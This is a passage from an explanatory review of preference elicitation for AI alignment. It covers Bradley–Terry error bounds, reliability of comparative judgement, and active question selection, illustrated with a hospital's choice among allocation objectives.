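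No method can bring the worst-case total error below an amount proportional to d²/n, and maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the Bradley–Terry model, achieves that rate on a well-connected graph. Since the total covers d scores, the error per score is proportional to d/n, which agrees with the circuit formula. When respondents compare all pairs equally often, λ₂ is 2/(d − 1) and the lower and upper bounds match up to constants, as they also do for a star. For a chain, λ₂ shrinks like 1/d³, so the bounds put the error somewhere between d³/n and d⁴/n. The same range applies when two groups of options are compared thoroughly within each group but only one pair connects them. A developer could easily create that graph by asking about medical rules in one survey and procedural rules in another, with a single shared question.

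Shah and colleagues also measured the error in score differences, weighting each pair by how often respondents compare it. By that measure, the minimax error is proportional to d/n for every connected graph, which is why all the designs in the 600-comparison table have the same figure, 0.141.

They tested how the graph affects error on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned 140 workers to one of five graphs and asked them to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. The full set of pairs generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest. The researchers could measure the error because these questions have correct answers. The experiments therefore support the advice about graphs but do not show that people's choices between objectives fit the model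 equally well.

With dozens of objectives, the developers don't need to ask about every pair. Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse but well-connected graph of compared pairs when the sample is small, because it achieves the same d²/n rate. Choosing the pairs at random usually works. Han and colleagues show that all the scores become accurate as the number of options grows, provided that the number of other options each one is compared with grows a little faster than the square of log d. In such graphs, the precision of the difference between two objectives' scores depends mainly on how many comparisons include each objective. If each of many objectives appears in 200 near-even comparisons, the standard error of any difference is about 0.2.

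### Weights instead of separate scores

The count is very different in an indirect survey, where the only unknowns are the k weights on features of the outcomes, such as life-years gained and average wait. Li and Xu treat both cases as one model, since giving each option its own score is the same as putting weights on features that identify the option.

The information from comparing two outcomes is p(1 − p) multiplied by a matrix made from the differences between their features. With a single feature that differs by x, the information about its weight is p(1 − p)x². *Reviving The Classics* (2025) concludes that a good set of questions has widely varying feature differences but avoids answers that are close to certain. With only one feature, these aims conflict because a bigger difference also makes the answer more predictable. The information is then highest when about 92 per cent of people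 choose the same option, not when they split evenly. With several features, the developers can meet both aims by pairing a policy that is far better on life-years with one that is far better on waiting time, which keeps the choice close although the differences are large.

Each question informs the developers about only one combination of weights, so the questions must also vary. Their feature differences must together cover every direction, which is the counterpart of having a connected graph. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) states this condition in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from those differences. Estimates are also less precise when some directions are covered only weakly. If two features are uncorrelated across the questions and choices are near even, 600 comparisons give each weight a standard error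 of 0.08, with features scaled so that their differences have variance 1. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard error is 0.19, and the developers need over five times as many answers to get back to 0.08.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the corresponding bound for reward models. Let g<sub>i</sub> be the true score gap in question i and ĝ<sub>i</sub> the estimated one. When the questions determine all the weights, then with probability at least 1 − α,

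$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i - g_i)^2} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

C is a constant, and γ is the value of p(1 − p) when the score gap equals the largest score that the assumptions allow. The typical error in the gaps therefore falls with the square root of n and rises with the square root of the number of weights. The formula does not include the number of outcomes.

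Suppose the hospital shows people 400 allocation policies, each described by four features. For a typical error of 0.14 on the pairs it asks about, the near-even calculation gives about 79,800 comparisons if every policy has its own score, and about 800 if four weights determine all the scores. The smaller number is enough only if a weighted sum of the four features describes people's preferences correctly. If respondents also object to policies that disadvantage older patients, and no feature records this, more answers will not remove the resulting error. Li and Xu describe a compromise in which each option also has a separate score for whatever the features miss, but this brings back most of the unknowns.

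In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give some evidence that coverage matters in practice. They define a connectivity measure that reduces to λ₂ for separate scores and to the smallest eigenvalue for weights. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them on held-out data from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, the data set with the highest connectivity to the test questions, was right 78 per cent of the time. Two data sets focused on safety had much lower connectivity, and their models scored 74 and 75 per cent. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82 per cent; that data set had lower connectivity than SHP but larger score gaps. The four data sets also differ in subject matter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of connectivity,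 and the model trained on the less connected of the two safety sets did slightly better than the other.

### Rankings of several options

Developers can also ask respondents to rank K options at once. Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways to estimate weights from these rankings. One fits a model of the whole ranking, and the other splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Both converge on the right weights, but with many rankings the whole-ranking method gives more precise estimates from the same data.

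Yet Zhu and colleagues' bound on the squared error contains an extra factor of K⁴ for the whole-ranking method but not for the split one. They say that this factor, which is 256 for rankings of four objectives, probably comes from a loose proof. If it were real, the better method would need hundreds of times more data. Shah and colleagues, who study people picking a favourite from several options, find that the number of options shown affects only the constant, not how the error scales with d and n. Both papers assume that this number is small and cite a recommendation to show people no more than seven options.

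### What the bounds assume

The bounds of Shah and colleagues require a known noise level, a connected graph, independent answers and a known limit on the scores. Without that limit, the worst-case error is infinite, because extreme scores produce answers that are almost always the same. The bounds also require developers to fix the pairs in advance rather than choose questions adaptively. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features.

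The most doubtful assumption is that one set of scores, with one noise level, explains all the answers. Xing gives an example of what can happen if it fails. In the hospital's terms, suppose that 100 people answer each question, that life-years beats both longest wait and worst off by 60 to 40, and that longest wait beats worst off by 88 to 12 because the difference between those two is easy to notice. When every pair has the same number of answers, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins. Longest wait has 128 and life-years has 120, so the model ranks longest wait first, although life-years won both of its comparisons. If the developers had not asked people to compare longest wait with worst off, the model would have ranked life-years first. The ranking then depends on which pairs are compared, and collecting more answers to the same questions does not help. Xing found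 inconsistencies of this kind in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise.

Even where the assumptions hold, the constants make the bounds useless for planning a survey. Zhu and colleagues leave C unspecified, and their bound treats every question as if it gave only as much information as the most lopsided possible question. The factor 1/γ² is 16 when all choices are even, about 40 if scores can reach 1.4, and over 22,000 if they can reach 5. The lower bounds err in the other direction. For more than nine options, Shah and colleagues' proof for differences between compared options gives a constant of at most 0.00005, while the near-even calculation gives about 4. A developer who used the smaller constant would conclude that a handful of answers might be enough.

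The bounds are more useful for comparing designs, though they don't show moderate differences. For example, a star and a full set of pairs have the same d²/n rate, but with many objectives the star needs almost twice as many comparisons to reach the same total error.

For an actual sample size, the circuit calculation with plausible scores is a better guide. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, justify this kind of calculation for large, sparse graphs. They derive confidence intervals and the exact constant in the squared error, and show that maximum likelihood attains the smallest possible constant. Li and Xu caution that large-sample formulas are questionable for short surveys. With only a few answers per objective, the developers can instead simulate the survey many times from the assumed scores, fit the model each time, and see how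 widely the estimates vary.

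## Whether a second sample would give the same values

A simulation shows how much the scores would vary if the developers' assumptions were right. Once the developers have real answers, they can estimate whether a second sample of people answering the same questions would give similar scores. The usual summary is a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in the estimated scores that is due to real differences between the options rather than error. Most of the evidence comes from comparative judgement, a method of marking schoolwork. Assessors repeatedly choose the better of two essays or exam scripts, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into marks.

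### Why equally precise scores can differ in reliability

Precision depends only on the size of the error in a score, while reliability also depends on how far apart the options' true scores are. Suppose the estimated scores have a mean squared error of 0.25, which gives each a standard error of about 0.5. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, their variance is 2.25 and the variance of the estimated scores is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.50, so the reliability is 2.25/2.50, or 0.90. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same error gives a reliability of 0.25/0.50, or 0.50.

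The scores are equally precise in both cases. A developer who asks people to compare several drafts of one principle should therefore expect a low coefficient even if everyone answers carefully. Adding an option that almost nobody likes could raise the coefficient.

A survey of 1,161 Baltimore residents shows the same effect in real data. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) split the respondents into random halves 1,000 times and used each half to rank 22 questions. The two halves' rankings typically correlated at 0.98 when the questions were ranked by average answer. The correlation was 0.88 for rankings by the difference between city and county residents, but only 0.35 for rankings by the difference between conservatives and liberals. Most of the questions were about local matters such as shops and travel, on which conservatives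 and liberals differed by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, so there was little real difference for the two halves to detect.

A reliability coefficient applies only to the set of options and the group of respondents it was estimated from. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (JoonHo Lee, 2026) cites an analysis of a single self-esteem questionnaire whose reliability ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 across 34 samples.

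### What a high coefficient leaves open

With 600 comparisons divided among all six pairs, the hospital's four scores have a reliability of about 0.97. That figure applies to the group's average scores. Individual respondents still disagree, and 40 per cent choose longest wait over life-years. Most of the variation in the scores comes from the lottery, which scores far below the other three, so reliability can be high even though 600 comparisons are too few to show which of longest wait and worst off scores higher.

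Reliability within one survey also does not measure stability over time. If the hospital repeats its survey after a pandemic, the scores may change because people have changed their minds, which nobody could have predicted by analyzing the first survey.

Validity, or whether the questions measure the right thing, is separate from reliability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators give answers without having an underlying preference. Such answers can still be reliable. If respondents with no view about two allocation rules tend to pick the one with the shorter description, a second sample will do the same and the scores will match. AI researchers seldom treat validity as an open question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 82 per cent of the papers it reviewed used preferences as a stand-in for values.

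### Calculating the two coefficients

Scale separation reliability uses the standard errors from the fitted model. The steps are:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons.
2. Calculate the variance of the estimated scores, SD².
3. Square the standard error of each score and take the average, MSE.
4. Subtract the average squared error from the variance and divide by the variance.

$$\text{separation reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

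The numerator estimates the variance of the true scores. If the options barely differ, MSE can exceed SD² and the coefficient is then negative.

Split-halves reliability does not use the model's standard errors:

1. Divide the respondents at random into two groups, keeping each person's answers together.
2. Fit the model separately to each group's comparisons.
3. Calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores.
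4. Repeat with new random splits, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and take the mean or median.

Each half contains only half the data, so r understates the reliability of the full survey. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates what the correlation would be between two samples of the full size:

$$\text{corrected reliability} = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

Psychologists derived this correction for tests with many items, but it also holds whenever halving the number of respondents doubles the error variance. In the example with a true variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 0.25, each half has an error variance of 0.50. The halves therefore correlate at 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, which the correction raises to 0.50.

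The meaning of a split-half correlation depends on what is split. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, reports a corrected split-half correlation computed by splitting the source items rather than the people. This shows whether other items would give similar results, but not whether other people would.

Splitting by respondent matters most when people hold different values and each answers several questions. Each person's answers are then correlated, and the model's standard errors are too small because they don't account for this. Suppose the true variance is 0.25 and the mean squared error calculated from the model's standard errors is also 0.25, but the design effect is 3, so the real error variance is 0.75. The estimated scores then have a variance of 1.00, and the separation formula gives a reliability of (1.00 − 0.25)/1.00 =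 0.75, although the true reliability is 0.25. Two halves split by respondent would correlate at 0.14, which the correction raises to the true value of 0.25.

Neither method detects a difference in spread between the two halves, because a correlation is the same even if one half's scores are all twice as far apart as the other's. Developers who need the size of the gaps between scores, and not just the order, also need to check that the two halves give similar spreads.

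### How many comparisons each item needs

Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, calculated separation coefficients and split-half correlations for 27 data sets, mostly from schools and universities. They concluded that the separation coefficient of a whole assessment is a fairly good estimate of the correlation between its halves. However, they used a lenient standard that allowed differences of up to 0.5, and in their results the separation coefficient could plausibly exceed the correlation by as much as 0.4.

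The same team later analysed 49 education data sets. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) quotes the team's tentative guideline of 10 to 14 comparisons per item for a separation reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90.

*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) recommends at least 41 comparisons per item. With that many, the separation coefficient fell no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95 per cent of simulated cases. The true reliability could be calculated because the simulations used known true scores. The figure of 41 comes from the hardest condition used for the guideline, 20 items with a true variance of 0.5. A margin of 0.05 requires 72 comparisons per item, and a margin of 0.01 more than 200. With fewer than 41, the scores may be reliable enough, but the researcher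 can't be confident of that from the coefficient.

Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten comparisons "for every representation", their word for an item. This looks like the bottom of the earlier guideline but is twice as many. Each comparison involves two items, so a study of 40 essays with 400 comparisons has collected ten comparisons per essay, while each essay has appeared in 20. Kinnear and colleagues count comparisons collected, and the other two guidelines count appearances. (One sentence in their paper tells researchers to multiply the number of items by 20 to reach 20 appearances, but by the paper's own formula the multiplier is 10.)

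| Guideline | Target | Appearances of each item | Comparisons collected per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert's team | Separation reliability of 0.70 | 10–14 | 5–7 |
| Verhavert's team | Separation reliability of 0.90 | 26–37 | 13–19 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | Separation reliability of 0.80 | 20 | 10 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | Coefficient within 0.10 of the truth | 41 | 21 |

### Evidence from 101 data sets

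Kinnear and colleagues had the largest collection of data. They asked the researchers behind 102 eligible papers for their raw comparisons and, with some further data sets those researchers offered, reanalysed 101 judging sessions. The median separation reliability was 0.91, and the median uncorrected split-halves reliability was 0.79. Most of the difference comes from halving the data, since the Spearman–Brown correction for this raises 0.79 to 0.88. These figures are high compared with those for the 889 psychological data sets in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, 52 per cent of which were below 0.80 on a similarly strict definition.

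The researchers then used regression to find which features of a study were associated with higher reliability, excluding sessions that chose pairs adaptively or may have done so. Reliability was higher in studies with more comparisons and lower in those with more items. The number of assessors made no significant difference once the regression accounted for both. Together, the numbers of comparisons and items explained 37 per cent of the variation in separation reliability and 30 per cent in split-halves reliability. The number of appearances per item alone explained 28 and 27 per cent, respectively.

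In regressions across different studies, a tenfold increase in appearances went with a rise of only 0.07 in separation reliability and 0.15 in split-halves reliability. The effect should be much larger within a single study. Under the general Spearman–Brown formula, ten times the data would raise a reliability of 0.70 to 0.96. The studies with many comparisons per item may have had items that were harder to tell apart, so the regressions are a poor guide to what a developer would gain by extending a survey.

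The advice to aim for a separation reliability of 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7, comes from another analysis of the same sessions. Kinnear and colleagues split the assessors into two halves, calculated the separation reliability of one half, and compared it with the correlation between the halves. When the separation reliability was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. Their regression line for whole sessions also supports the higher threshold. At a separation reliability of 0.7, it predicts a split-halves correlation of 0.38, or 0.55 after correction. At 0.8, the corrected value is 0.73.

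Whether 0.8 is high enough depends on what the scores are for. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* traces the usual thresholds to the psychologist Jum Nunnally, who recommended 0.70 for early research but 0.90 for applied decisions. The 0.90 threshold surely applies to a tool used to ration treatment.

### Inflation when earlier answers determine the pairs

Some comparative-judgement systems choose each pair adaptively, usually by pairing items with close provisional scores. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, the 19 adaptive sessions had an average separation reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for 32 non-adaptive sessions with a similar range of appearances per item. This does not show that the adaptive scores were better, because Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found in simulations that adaptive pairing can produce reliability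 coefficients above 0.8 from purely random answers.

Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, explain how this happens. Early scores rest on a few answers, so an essay can get a high provisional score by winning its first comparisons by luck. The algorithm then pairs it mainly with other high-scoring essays, which gives assessors less chance to contradict the early result. The estimated scores spread out, which increases SD² in the formula, while the standard errors shrink or stay about the same.

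In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) obtained a reliability coefficient of 0.97 for English essays paired adaptively. The coefficient was 0.82 (0.84 in the journal version) when assessors compared every pair in a subset of the essays, and 0.70 (0.72 in the journal version) in a separate non-adaptive study. The non-adaptive scores nevertheless correlated slightly better with examiners' marks than the adaptive scores did.

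Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer avoid the inflation by comparing each new item only with a reference set whose scores are already fixed. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different coefficient, which compares the spread of the scores with the uncertainty that remains after a Bayesian analysis. This coefficient rose along with accuracy in the paper's synthetic experiments. A developer who chooses questions adaptively should not rely on the ordinary separation coefficient.

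### From schoolwork to contested values

About three-quarters of Kinnear and colleagues' data sets come from education. Essays vary widely in quality, and estimated scores in comparative judgement typically have a standard deviation between 1.5 and 3.5. The standard deviation for the hospital's four objectives is about 0.5. Reliability depends on this spread, so the guidelines for essays do not apply to the objectives.

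The next table shows how much difference this makes, using the separation formula and assuming many items in random pairs. The essay figures use a true variance of 1.59, which Crompvoets and colleagues drew from a real set of student writing.

| Target reliability | Appearances needed, essays | Appearances needed, objectives with standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 10 | about 40 |
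| 0.80 | about 17 | about 70 |
| 0.90 | about 38 | about 160 |

The figures for essays closely match the published guidelines, which suggests that the guidelines mainly reflect how much schoolwork varies. Objectives closer together need about four times as many appearances.

Teachers also have similar training and are trying to judge the same quality, though they may disagree about a particular essay. When people want different things, their choices partly cancel out and the pooled scores move closer together, which lowers reliability however many answers there are. The closest examples in Kinnear and colleagues' collection are three sessions in which members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each product appeared in over 100 comparisons, yet separation reliability stayed below 0.8. With that many comparisons, such low reliability implies that the true scores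 had a standard deviation of at most about 0.4.

The judges' expertise seems to matter too. In Verhavert and colleagues' data, nine professors of medicine compared students' reflections on their internships and reached a separation reliability of 0.77 with 19 appearances per text. A group of 35 laypeople reached only 0.67 on the same texts, even with 30 appearances each. Respondents to a public survey about allocation rules are probably more like the laypeople.

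Disagreement can also make the separation coefficient too high, as in the example with a design effect of 3. Crompvoets and colleagues warn that the coefficient may overestimate reliability when raters judge by different underlying scales, and perhaps when the true variance is below 1. Both conditions are likely in a survey about values. Kinnear and colleagues' most extreme session had nine novice assessors, a separation reliability of 0.76 and a split-halves reliability of 0.26, or 0.41 after correction. Kinnear and colleagues suggest that researchers need only report the separation coefficient, which seems wrong for contested values, though they recommend adding the split-halves figure when the application is substantially new.

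A further difficulty is that the hospital has only four objectives, whereas half of Kinnear and colleagues' sessions had 40 items or more. Ten comparisons per objective would give the hospital 40 in total, fewer than seven for each of the six pairs. The standard error of a score difference would then be about 0.55, and the developers would have roughly an 11 per cent chance of detecting that life-years scores higher than longest wait.

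Split-half reliability is also erratic with only four objectives. If the scores from both halves were pure noise, their correlation would be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so a single split would exceed 0.7 about 15 per cent of the time. The hospital would learn more if its developers resampled the original respondents with replacement, refitted the scores, and repeated this a thousand times to see how often life-years still comes first.

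## Choosing each question from the answers so far

In all the designs so far, the developers fix the questions before anyone answers. With active selection, they choose each new question based on what earlier answers left uncertain. If the first few dozen respondents nearly all reject the lottery, the hospital can stop asking about it. Spreading 600 comparisons over the three remaining rules instead of four raises the chance of detecting that life-years beats longest wait from about 80 to about 93 per cent.

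### Expected information gain

To pick the next question, developers usually calculate how much they can expect its answer to reduce their uncertainty about people's values. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls this rule standard in preference learning. Let r be a possible set of values, Q a question and a its answer. The expected information gain is

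$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(a \mid Q, r)\big]$$

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer with two options has an entropy of 1 bit if it is as unpredictable as a coin toss and 0 if it is certain. The first term is the developers' uncertainty about the answer, given what they have learned so far. The second is the uncertainty they would still have if they knew the respondent's values, averaged over all the values they consider possible.

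Suppose a respondent cares mainly about either life-years or waiting time, and the developers think the two are equally likely. The table compares three questions about pairs of allocation policies, using assumed probabilities.

| Policies compared | Chance of choosing the first, if life-years matter most | Chance of choosing the first, if waiting matters most | First term | Second term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
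| Two nearly identical policies | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One better on both counts | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| One better on life-years, one on waiting | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The question about nearly identical policies looks as useful as the real trade-off on the first term alone, because the developers cannot predict either answer. The second term rules it out because respondents would choose between those policies at random whatever they valued, so their answers would reveal nothing. The trade-off question remains useful because respondents mostly know what they want and the developers do not.

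An older rule, volume removal, lacks this protection. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options is optimal under that rule. In their example, a robot can move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. In their user studies, with 15 people in simulated tasks and 12 with a physical robot, participants found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal. In the two tasks where the researchers asked, participants also preferred the resulting behaviour. The studies did not include random questions.

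Near-even questions can still be valuable, as the earlier Fisher information calculations showed. When little uncertainty remains and β is 1, the gain from one comparison is roughly 0.72 × p(1 − p) × the variance of the estimated score gap. A near-even question is therefore worth asking while the size of the gap is uncertain, but not once developers know the two options are practically tied.

### Active inverse reward design

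Mindermann and colleagues applied information gain to direct comparisons between reward functions. They built on inverse reward design, which treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a literal instruction. Their active version replaces the single act of writing with a series of small choices:

1. The developers draw a pool of candidate reward functions and work out how a system optimising each one would behave in a training environment.
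2. They show the designer a few of these candidates, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour.
3. They update the probability of every possible true reward function according to how well it explains the choice.
4. They use the updated probabilities to find the next set of candidates with the highest expected information gain, and repeat.

The choice model in the third step is the exponential rule from the first section. If r is the true reward function, the probability that the designer picks candidate w from the set Q is

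$$P(w \mid r, Q) = \frac{e^{\beta V_r(w)}}{\sum_{w' \in Q} e^{\beta V_r(w')}}$$

V<sub>r</sub>(w) is the value under r of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment. With two candidates, P(w | r, Q) follows the Bradley–Terry model. The new probability of each r is proportional to its old probability times P(w | r, Q).

The last step needs a shortcut, because a pool of 100 candidates contains about 75 million sets of five. The researchers start with one random candidate and repeatedly add the one that raises the gain most, which takes only a few hundred calculations. In their tests, these greedy questions worked as well as the best of 10,000 random ones.

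The flight-shopping example shows why it helps to ask about poor objectives. Alice, the designer, would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. She adjusts her reward function until the assistant books the best available flight, a $7 nonstop. The result shows that she dislikes stops, but the $7 flight would be the best whether or not she minded flying overnight. The developers therefore ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would book a $6 red-eye, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would not want either flight when the $7 one is available, but she picks the second function because avoiding the red-eye is worth more to her than the extra $2. Her answer shows the developers that she dislikes red-eyes, a preference she forgot to include in her reward function.

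If a perfectly consistent designer chooses the best of ten reward functions, there are ten possible outcomes. But enough pairwise choices can reveal the full order of all ten, which has about 3.6 million possibilities.

### How well it worked in simulation

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and navigating a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The true reward function was one of a million possibilities. After each of 20 questions, the researchers planned in new environments using the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions, and measured how much value was lost. Actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones, especially later, when a random question was unlikely to address what was still uncertain.

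In a different test, with 10,000 possible reward functions, they also found that choosing from small sets had given better results than choosing from the full set by the fifth question. This supports asking about poor objectives, but it is not evidence for active selection, because the questions were chosen at random.

The researchers simulated every answer with the same choice model and β of 0.5 that they used for inference. Real respondents will not match the model so exactly. The paper tested one kind of mismatch, in which the true reward function included interactions between features but the inference allowed only weighted sums. The remaining uncertainty became small, yet the system still performed badly in new environments.

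### Tournament pairing and long lists

When there are many options, developers can pair items with similar scores so far, as a Swiss chess tournament pairs players. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated this for 100 items. Its best method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs and then favours pairs with a high p(1 − p). That criterion keeps only the first entropy term, so the method can keep pairing items already known to be nearly tied.

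With random pairs, the Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform Swiss InfoGain. The paper says that Swiss InfoGain needed 86 per cent fewer, which implies about 2,500. Elsewhere, it says that the method used about 550 comparisons and achieved a higher correlation with the true values than the 0.96 obtained by comparing all 4,950 pairs. The figure of 2,500 is more plausible, because each item appears only 11 times in 550 comparisons. At the paper's stated win rates, this would limit the correlation to about 0.89 if every answer picked a winner, although the simulation also allowed ties, which can add information. Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability coefficients, but this is not a concern here because the researchers compared the estimates with known true values.

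Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, studied the case where developers want only the best option. After each answer, their method re-ranks the options, then compares the top one with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. Respondents say how many times better one option is than the other, which gives more information than a two-way choice. With 15 options, 30 comparisons and the highest noise level, the method found the best option in 56 per cent of simulated runs, against 44 per cent for random questions. With seven options, 14 comparisons and the same noise, it did so in 71 per cent, against 67 per cent for random questions. With seven options, re-ranking after each answer gave almost the same results as keeping the initial order. A hospital with four objectives would probably also gain little from the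 method, beyond no longer choosing questions at random.

A question can be informative without helping with the decision. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also tested a rule that picks questions to make all the scores more precise. It did well on the overall ranking, but with 15 options and medium noise it found the winner slightly less often than picking questions at random did.

### Tests with people and with language models

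The most relevant human test is Johnston and colleagues' survey about critical-care beds, which compared active and random questions. The active questions led to a policy that respondents preferred for 21 per cent more users. The respondents were real people making moral trade-offs, so the benefit extends beyond simulations.

More recent studies come mainly from robotics and test improvements to active selection. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer ten questions in each of two tasks about how a robot should carry coffee. The researchers assumed the robot had already learned some preferences from demonstrations but not others. Starting with wide uncertainty about only the missing preferences made the estimates significantly more accurate, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on. However, participants answered according to goals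 the researchers gave them, not their own values. They also answered only actively selected questions, and the researchers tested random questions only in simulation.

Telling people what to focus on also has drawbacks. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, the estimates sometimes got worse after the first few questions, because answers about one feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. Some participants disliked the restriction. In a survey about values, the instruction could change how much weight people put on a feature.

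Developers can also invent situations to distinguish between the sets of weights that still fit the answers. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several of these sets and generates the best behaviour for each. It then searches for an environment in which two of these behaviours make the most informative pair. In simulations and a user study, its questions produced more accurate reward functions than existing methods did. The hospital could similarly make up patient lists for which the best policy differs between two plausible sets of weights.

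Results from language-model training are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects the prompts on which a model's responses vary most, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in estimated reward. The method gave negligible improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. The main exception was one small model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed during training with random pairs but not with selected ones. AI judges supplied the answers, the models had at most seven billion parameters, and the only selection method tested did not use information gain. The result is therefore weak evidence about surveys of people, but it shows that developers should always include random questions as a baseline.

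*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that some selection methods do worse than random selection. Methods designed to find the best responses did find them, but often paired two good responses, without the clear difference in quality that training needs.

### When active selection loses its advantage

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case against active selection for moral questions. They argue that the method relies on stable preferences, a suitable model and limited noise, and that all three conditions may fail for moral judgements. They simulated people answering 5 to 50 comparisons, chosen either at random or by one of two active methods, and tested how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 further choices. One active method used information gain, and the other picked the comparison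 whose answer was hardest to predict.

To simulate unstable preferences, each simulated person's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some people began to consider only one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, information gain usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 answers of the change. But with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse, because their earlier questions were meant to refine preferences the person no longer held.

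In a second set of simulations, people used rules that the fitted model could not represent. Some followed a decision tree, for example treating all patients over 50 alike. Others let the importance of one feature depend on another, or considered a feature that was missing from the data. Active selection still performed better when the mismatch between the rules and the model was small, but it lost most or all of its advantage when the mismatch was large.

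The effect of noise depended on its source. If people sometimes misjudged which option was better, mostly when the two were close in value, choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random even at high noise levels. The advantage disappeared at almost any noise level when people's weights varied from one question to the next. This is probably because choice models like the one above account for mistakes between close options, but not for changes in what a person values.

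The last result may also apply to public surveys, because differences between people can produce the same data as changes in one person's weights. Active selection may therefore add little when developers pool answers from people who disagree. It is more likely to help if each respondent answers many questions and developers choose each one based on that person's earlier answers.

In these simulations, active selection works best when there are few features, respondents change their minds early if at all, the model is roughly right, and respondents make errors mainly when the options are close. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring early answers or giving them less weight, and using a model that allows features to interact. They point out that these fixes require developers to know which problem they have. The simulations also don't show how often real respondents behave in these ways.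 Johnston and colleagues' survey suggests that active selection can still help with moral questions.

### When to stop asking

Active selection lets developers end a survey once further answers stop being worthwhile. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, measured in the same units as information, and prove that developers should stop when every question's expected gain is below its penalty. Later questions cannot make up the loss, because each answer tends to leave less for the others to add. For a pair that developers expect to be close, with a standard deviation of 1 for the score gap, the first answer adds about 0.14 bits. Once the standard error has fallen to 0.14, another answer adds less than 0.004 bits.

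This rule treats all information as equally useful, although a hospital that only wants to find the best rule doesn't need to know more about the worst ones. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek base their rule on the decision instead. For each rival, they calculate the probability that it beats the current leader by more than a tolerance, such as 5 per cent. They stop the survey when these probabilities add up to 10 per cent or less, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

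In simulations with 11 or 15 options, the stopping rule saved between 11 and 36 per cent of the questions that the limit allowed beyond an initial set. But the survey reached the limit without satisfying the rule in 30 to 72 per cent of runs, and the developers should report when this happens. When the rule ended the survey, the chosen option fell short by more than the tolerance in at most 9.5 per cent of cases. That figure rose to over 17 per cent at the highest noise level when the researchers assumed too little noise at the start.

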